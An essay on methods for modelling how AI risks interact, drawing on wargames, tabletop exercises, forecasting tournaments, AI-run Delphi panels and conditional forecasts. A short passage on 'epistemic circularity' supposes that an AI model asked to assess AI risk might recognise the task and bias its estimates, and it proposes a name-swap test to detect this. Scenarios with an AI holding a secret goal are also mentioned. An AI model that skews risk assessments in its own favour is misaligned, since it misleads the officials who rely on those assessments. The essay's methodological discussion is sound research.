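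In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between 2020 and 2024. In its standard form, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team decides what AI research to fund and chooses up to two other actions. The teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' plans, and a facilitator then works out the results. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

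The limit of two actions per turn creates an interaction that is easy to overlook on paper. A government team that uses both actions on a cyberattack can't negotiate a treaty in the same turn. The cyberattack and the arms race can interact without directly affecting each other, because they compete for the same people's attention.

An interviewer then asked the three senior facilitators what they had learned from almost 200 hours of play. They reported several patterns:

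- Races to build advanced AI were destabilising.
- Teams often reached international agreements, but the agreements came under strain.
- Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of states.
- Cybersecurity had a critical effect on AI development.
- Unexpected crises could change the whole course of a game.

Most of these are links between risks or between a risk and the response to it. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game to resemble a race among powerful rivals, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that racing turned out to be harmful. The findings also come from the memories of people who helped create the game. Even an exact count of the games that ended in disaster would only describe how these players behaved under these rules, not how likely a real disaster is.

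Games probably teach us more when the players would make the real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

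That support made the cyber crisis harder to handle. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state considered a strategic asset. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer told them. A cyber specialist looking only at the attacks could easily have missed both problems.

In the second half of the exercise, a rival published an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer reduce the attacks by pressuring one company. The organizers wrote this twist, so the exercise can show how officials respond to such a release, but not what rivals would do. The officials asked, for example, for agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, because they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of dealing with it.

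### Why detailed stories are persuasive

The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often break this rule, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. They do so because a combination can seem more typical, or easier to imagine, than one of its parts.

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, a group of forecasters estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one of the forecasts,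 so the first group can't have taken theirs to mean a suspension without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman found that experts as well as lay people violated the rule.

Scenarios seem especially likely to produce this mistake. Take-Off includes an arms race, a public–private partnership, a leaked memo and an AI system with a secret goal, and each detail helps the others make sense. If a story depends on six developments, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 12% chance, but readers may think it is much more likely. The office also tells readers that they need to keep "suspending disbelief" to some extent to get value from scenarios, which is good advice for exploring a future but not for judging how likely it is.

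However, the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. A commenter on LessWrong's *conjunction fallacy* page points out that if a detailed forecast gets a higher probability than a plain one, either the detailed estimate is too high or the plain one is too low. The forecasters who were asked only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion as a possible cause.

This resembles the fault-tree experiment, in which people underestimated causes missing from a diagram. A story about how a cyberattack could worsen an epidemic may correct such neglect, or it may make a remote danger seem likely. It could do both, by raising someone's estimate from far too low to somewhat too high. Scenario writers can reduce the risk of overestimation by telling several conflicting stories, since readers cannot consistently consider them all probable.

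### Choosing a policy without probabilities

When critics object that scenarios lack probabilities, the usual reply is that planners can look for measures that work in every scenario. Better computer security in hospitals, for example, would help in both Open Frontier and Take-Off, so an official can see that it is a good idea without knowing which scenario is more likely, although its cost still matters.

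The reply is weaker when a measure helps in one future and does harm in another. Suppose a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would prevent 10 units of harm in a future like Open Frontier, but cause 5 units in a future like Take-Off by concentrating power further. If these were the only possible futures, the ban would be worthwhile as long as the first was more than half as likely as the second. An official would have to compare their probabilities, but a rough comparison is enough, and judging whether one future is more than half as likely as another is much easier than giving an exact figure for each.

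Officials can also look for signs of which future they are heading towards, as the Government Office for Science suggests. An obvious sign is the gap between open and closed models, which is about 18 months in Transformation Economy and much smaller in Open Frontier. In November 2026 the gap on hacking tasks was about five months, which is closer to Open Frontier, at least for that skill.

There is less evidence that scenarios have changed anyone's decisions. The most famous case is the oil company Shell, which, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, used scenarios to handle the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. But this is one company in one crisis, and people are more likely to retell successes than cases where scenarios made no difference. Shell could also have done well for other reasons.

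In her foreword to the 2026 scenarios, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, writes that departments have used the earlier set to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. The officials who dealt with the FlowGPT crisis left with a list of priorities, including independent testing of AI models and a review of how exposed their infrastructure was to attack. That list wouldn't count as a changed decision until their governments acted on it.

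## Whether estimates of interactions can be tested

Scenario writers and people who build Bayesian networks mostly agree that AI risks affect one another, but they disagree about whether any numerical estimates of those effects can be trusted. An official who distrusts the estimates will prefer scenarios without probabilities, while one who trusts them will want to know how much harm each safeguard prevents.

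*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) grew out of a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed this problem. It covers cyber misuse, CBRN weapons and some kinds of loss of control, but not concentration of power.

### What it costs to model dependence

Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. According to the workshop paper, modellers can rarely justify this, because an AI system that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others. But dropping the assumption requires estimating the correlation between every pair of parameters, which means 10 estimates for five parameters and 45 for ten.

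Those estimates can also contradict each other. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If one parameter has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. An expert who estimates 45 correlations by intuition may well break a rule like this.

The workshop paper warns that modelling dependence can add so much uncertainty that it is no longer worth doing. Suppose an expert's guess at a correlation is typically off by 0.3. If the true correlation is 0.1, assuming zero is more accurate because it is off by only 0.1, but if the true correlation is 0.6, the expert's guess is better. Estimating a link is therefore worthwhile when the link is stronger than the usual error in estimating it.

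This is a good argument for leaving out weakly supported links, but it doesn't make independence a safe default. A model that sets every correlation to zero leaves out the uncertainty about them, so it looks more precise than it is. A modeller could include the few links with strong support, such as the effect of general capability on several risks, and state that the rest are set to zero.

### Several simple models

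The workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models. A regulator asking whether a risk has crossed a threshold needs a different model from a company choosing between safeguards. Comparing models built on different assumptions also shows which assumptions matter.

Weather forecasters combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They can do this because they find out every day whether their forecasts were right. Nobody can calculate such weights for models of AI catastrophe, so analysts would have to choose the weights themselves or compare the models without any.

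*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore treats rankings as more promising. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order by how much harm they prevent, and that order may be all a company needs to know.

Models that leave out the same link between risks can all produce the same wrong ranking. Suppose better email filters would prevent $30 million of expected cyber losses, and stronger protection for an AI model's weights would prevent $20 million. Ten cyber models could all rank the filters first. But if theft of the weights also raises biological risk, and protecting them would prevent another $15 million of expected harm there, protecting the weights should rank first, with a total of $35 million. Agreement between models is more reassuring when at least one of them includes links between domains.

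A regulator also can't use rankings to judge whether a risk is tolerable. The workshop participants thought many current methods give something like a lower bound on risk, because the methods cover only selected scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

AI modellers have no records of the catastrophes they study, so they cannot check their predictions against past events as flood modellers can. They build their models partly to prevent the catastrophes that would produce such records.

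Years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence about which estimate is right. If one model puts the chance of a joint cyber and biological catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 3.25%, ten years without one would favour the first model by only about 1.26 to 1 (0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.9675¹⁰).

Modellers can still do a sensitivity analysis, changing doubtful inputs to see which ones affect the result, as Gordon recommends for cross-impact matrices. This can test a link whose strength is uncertain, but not one the model leaves out. The workshop participants also wanted modellers to record their assumptions and the evidence for each, which would at least let an outsider notice a missing link.

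Another check is whether the same variables remain the most important when different experts supply the inputs. Importance could be measured with Shapley values, as suggested in the workshop paper. A variable's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result across every order in which the variables could be added. Suppose weak security alone adds 2 points of risk, a capable AI system alone adds 3, and the two together add 11. Weak security adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. The AI system adds 3 or 9, so its value is 6.

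| Order | Added by weak security | Added by the capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 2 | 9 |
| Capability first | 8 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 6 |

A stable ranking would suggest that the model is coherent, though not that it is right. It would also be a poor guide to interactions. In this example, 6 of the 11 points arise only when both variables are present, and the Shapley values split those points equally between the two. Someone who saw only the Shapley values, 5 and 6, couldn't tell that the variables interact.

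Researchers can also test one part of a model by experiment. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 153 participants had eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% in the AI group.

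Those percentages represent about five and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The models are also well over a year old. Still, the trial provides direct evidence about one step between general AI capability and biological risk. It didn't test the later steps, such as whether a more skilled novice would go on to cause an outbreak.

Cyber modellers can also run a model on past years and compare its output with recorded incidents. The workshop participants expected this to be difficult. Sources give different figures for the damage an attack did, and they rarely record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against. Testing an interaction this way would be harder still, because it would require records of how one incident led to another.

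### Who can supply the numbers

Until modellers have better data, they have to rely on judgement. The workshop participants considered specialists, skilled general forecasters and AI systems as sources of that judgement. Specialists who understand both AI and the threat are rare, and general forecasters may lack the technical knowledge.

The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either specialists or "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people from the two groups for a tournament on existential risk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists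 had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three tests, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial's results erred in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
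|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and did worst, though there were only 17 of them. The two studies suggest that people can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will help with laboratory work. Estimates of how AI capability affects biological risk depend on both predictions.

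AI systems are much cheaper to ask. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had matched superforecasters on its test of real-world questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also reported that professional forecasters beat AI systems.

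Many numbers in a risk model, such as the chance that a certain type of attacker succeeds against a certain type of target, can never be checked against an outcome. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether AI systems can estimate such numbers. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. A language model played all five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and wrote the summaries.

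Because the real quantities cannot be observed, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a substitute task with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and a description of the agent. This test used a single round, without the discussion. Estimates from the two leading models they tried had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of about 5 percentage points. Averaging the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, most of the panel's accuracy disappeared, so that accuracy had depended on prior information about them.

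The panels were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Discussion also made them look more certain. In a ransomware study, discussion cut the average difference between experts played by the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but experts played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. An analyst who used only one model would miss most of the disagreement.

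Lorenz and Fritz also compared the AI panels' estimates with humans' estimates of the chance that an attacker with AI help would develop working malware. One model's panel came within 5 points of a human panel on average. A second human panel had differed from the first by almost 17 points, so matching one group of experts isn't strong evidence that an estimate is right.

A mistake in the ransomware study may be the most useful result for anyone interested in interactions. According to the study's briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five AI experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. Their answers came much closer to the human ones once the researchers reworded the question. Every estimate of an interaction has a condition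 like "those who pay", and panels can easily lose track of it. Lorenz and Fritz otherwise tested single quantities and didn't ask how one depends on another.

Using AI systems in this way also means asking them to help estimate the risks they pose. The workshop paper calls this "epistemic circularity". A more capable system might recognise that it is assessing AI risk and bias its answers, and even an honest one could repeat errors from its training data. Using models from several developers helps with the first problem more than the second, because the models learn from much of the same text. Researchers could look for crude bias by swapping the names in the briefing, so that a model sees its own developer's system described as a rival's. If the estimated risk changes when only the names have changed, the panel is unsuitable for this work.

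### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasting, in which people estimate conditional probabilities, is the most direct way to put a number on an interaction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply it to AI. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that chance. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

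"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected to change their minds, which they could do for bad reasons. The first questions resolve in 2030, and the results will mainly show whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

A later study gives an early hint that experts' estimates of interactions may be unreliable. The institute's 2025 panel, described in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, included 46 biology and biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the panel didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. If everyone had updated as the experts predicted, later estimates should have been much closer to 1.5%,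 but the median in Parry and colleagues' first survey was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the second panel had different members and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but it is a reason to doubt the fivefold increase.

Parry and colleagues have since collected conditional forecasts whose conditions a future trial could meet. The median forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI completed the tasks and only 5% of those without it did. This was about twice the estimate without that assumption, so forecasters thought a fivefold difference in completion rates would only double the risk.

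More recent forecasts mostly cover the effects of common causes, such as the speed of AI progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted in May and June 2026 that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. They also put the chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if progress is rapid. The published results don't include estimates of how a wave of cybercrime would affect the chance of authoritarian rule, or the reverse.

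These forecasts are also hard to score. The experts predicted 2026 losses of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI should publish its figure for 2026 in 2027, but the two scenarios depend on how far AI gets by 2030, so nobody will know until then which forecast to compare it with. The other forecast can never be scored, because its condition won't have been met.

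Researchers can check conditional forecasts for contradictions without waiting to see what happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes sets of questions about the probability of an event overall, if a second event happens, and if it doesn't. As in Gordon's matrix, the first answer must be a weighted average of the other two. A forecaster can pass this check and still be wrong about every number.

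Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used simulated worlds to get around the missing outcomes. They paused a strategy game, ran it forward 1,000 times from the same point, and counted how often one event followed when another had happened. They then gave 24 AI models a report on the paused game, asked for a forecast, revealed one true fact about what came next, and asked again.

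When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the updates did not improve their forecasts.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 |
| Average from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 |
| True overall probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 |

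In this game, someone who had accurate separate probabilities but ignored every link would easily have beaten all the models. This gives some support to assessing risks separately, though the models had only a short report on the game and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

The result was different in a simulated epidemic, where the models had to predict infections if a share of the population was vaccinated. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Vaccination has a large effect through a well-understood mechanism, so conditional estimates may be more trustworthy for links like that. In a city simulation, the models also overestimated rare events, giving them an average probability of 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%, so their estimates of catastrophes may also be unreliable.

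### A feasible comparison of methods

None of these studies compares ways of finding interactions. Researchers could adapt the three-group experiment on whether lists cause neglect. One group would again get a plain list of risks, another would fill in a cross-impact matrix, and the third would work through a set of scenarios. The groups should have similar expertise and forecasting records, and the same number of hours. Each person would then name the ten most important links between risks, propose a way to interrupt each one, and forecast pairs of events whose outcomes will be known within a year.

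The limit of ten links is needed because a matrix prompts people to consider every pair of risks, so the matrix group would otherwise name more links whether or not they were real. Reviewers who don't know which method each person used should judge the links. As in the fault-tree experiment, a difference between groups would show that the format changed people's answers. The forecasts would help to show whether it improved them.

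Forecasters have already considered suitable events. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in G20 countries, drew 67 forecasters and resolved in just over six months. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a small survey that included a question on the chance of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled on the assumption that AI made the necessary hacking skills widely available. One year's outcome can't show whether tripling was right, so the experiment would need many events.

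It should also ask for the probability of every combination of events, because a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never happens. For example, two events might each have a 30% chance of happening, with a link between them that makes them more likely to happen together.

| Outcome | Forecast with the link | Forecast assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 20% | 9% |
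| Only the first | 10% | 21% |
| Only the second | 10% | 21% |
| Neither | 60% | 49% |

Even if the first forecast is exactly right, the second will score better whenever only one of the events happens, which is one time in five. If forecasts are scored by squared error, researchers would need about 100 pairs of events, unrelated to each other, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically clear difference. Events in the same year are seldom unrelated, since many depend on how fast AI improves, so the real number would be higher. An experiment of this size could detect strong links between fairly common events, but not weak links or links between rare catastrophes.

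Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI risks. McCaslin and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions but had no outcomes to score, while Lee and colleagues had outcomes but didn't compare methods. Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving the three groups a simulated world in which the researchers know how strong every link is. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, proposed something similar in 2017. Forecasters would read reports of computer-played *Civilization* games, which researchers could rerun. A simulation would give an answer in days and could include as many rare disasters as the researchers wanted. But a method that works there might fail on real AI risks, so the year-long version would still be worth running.
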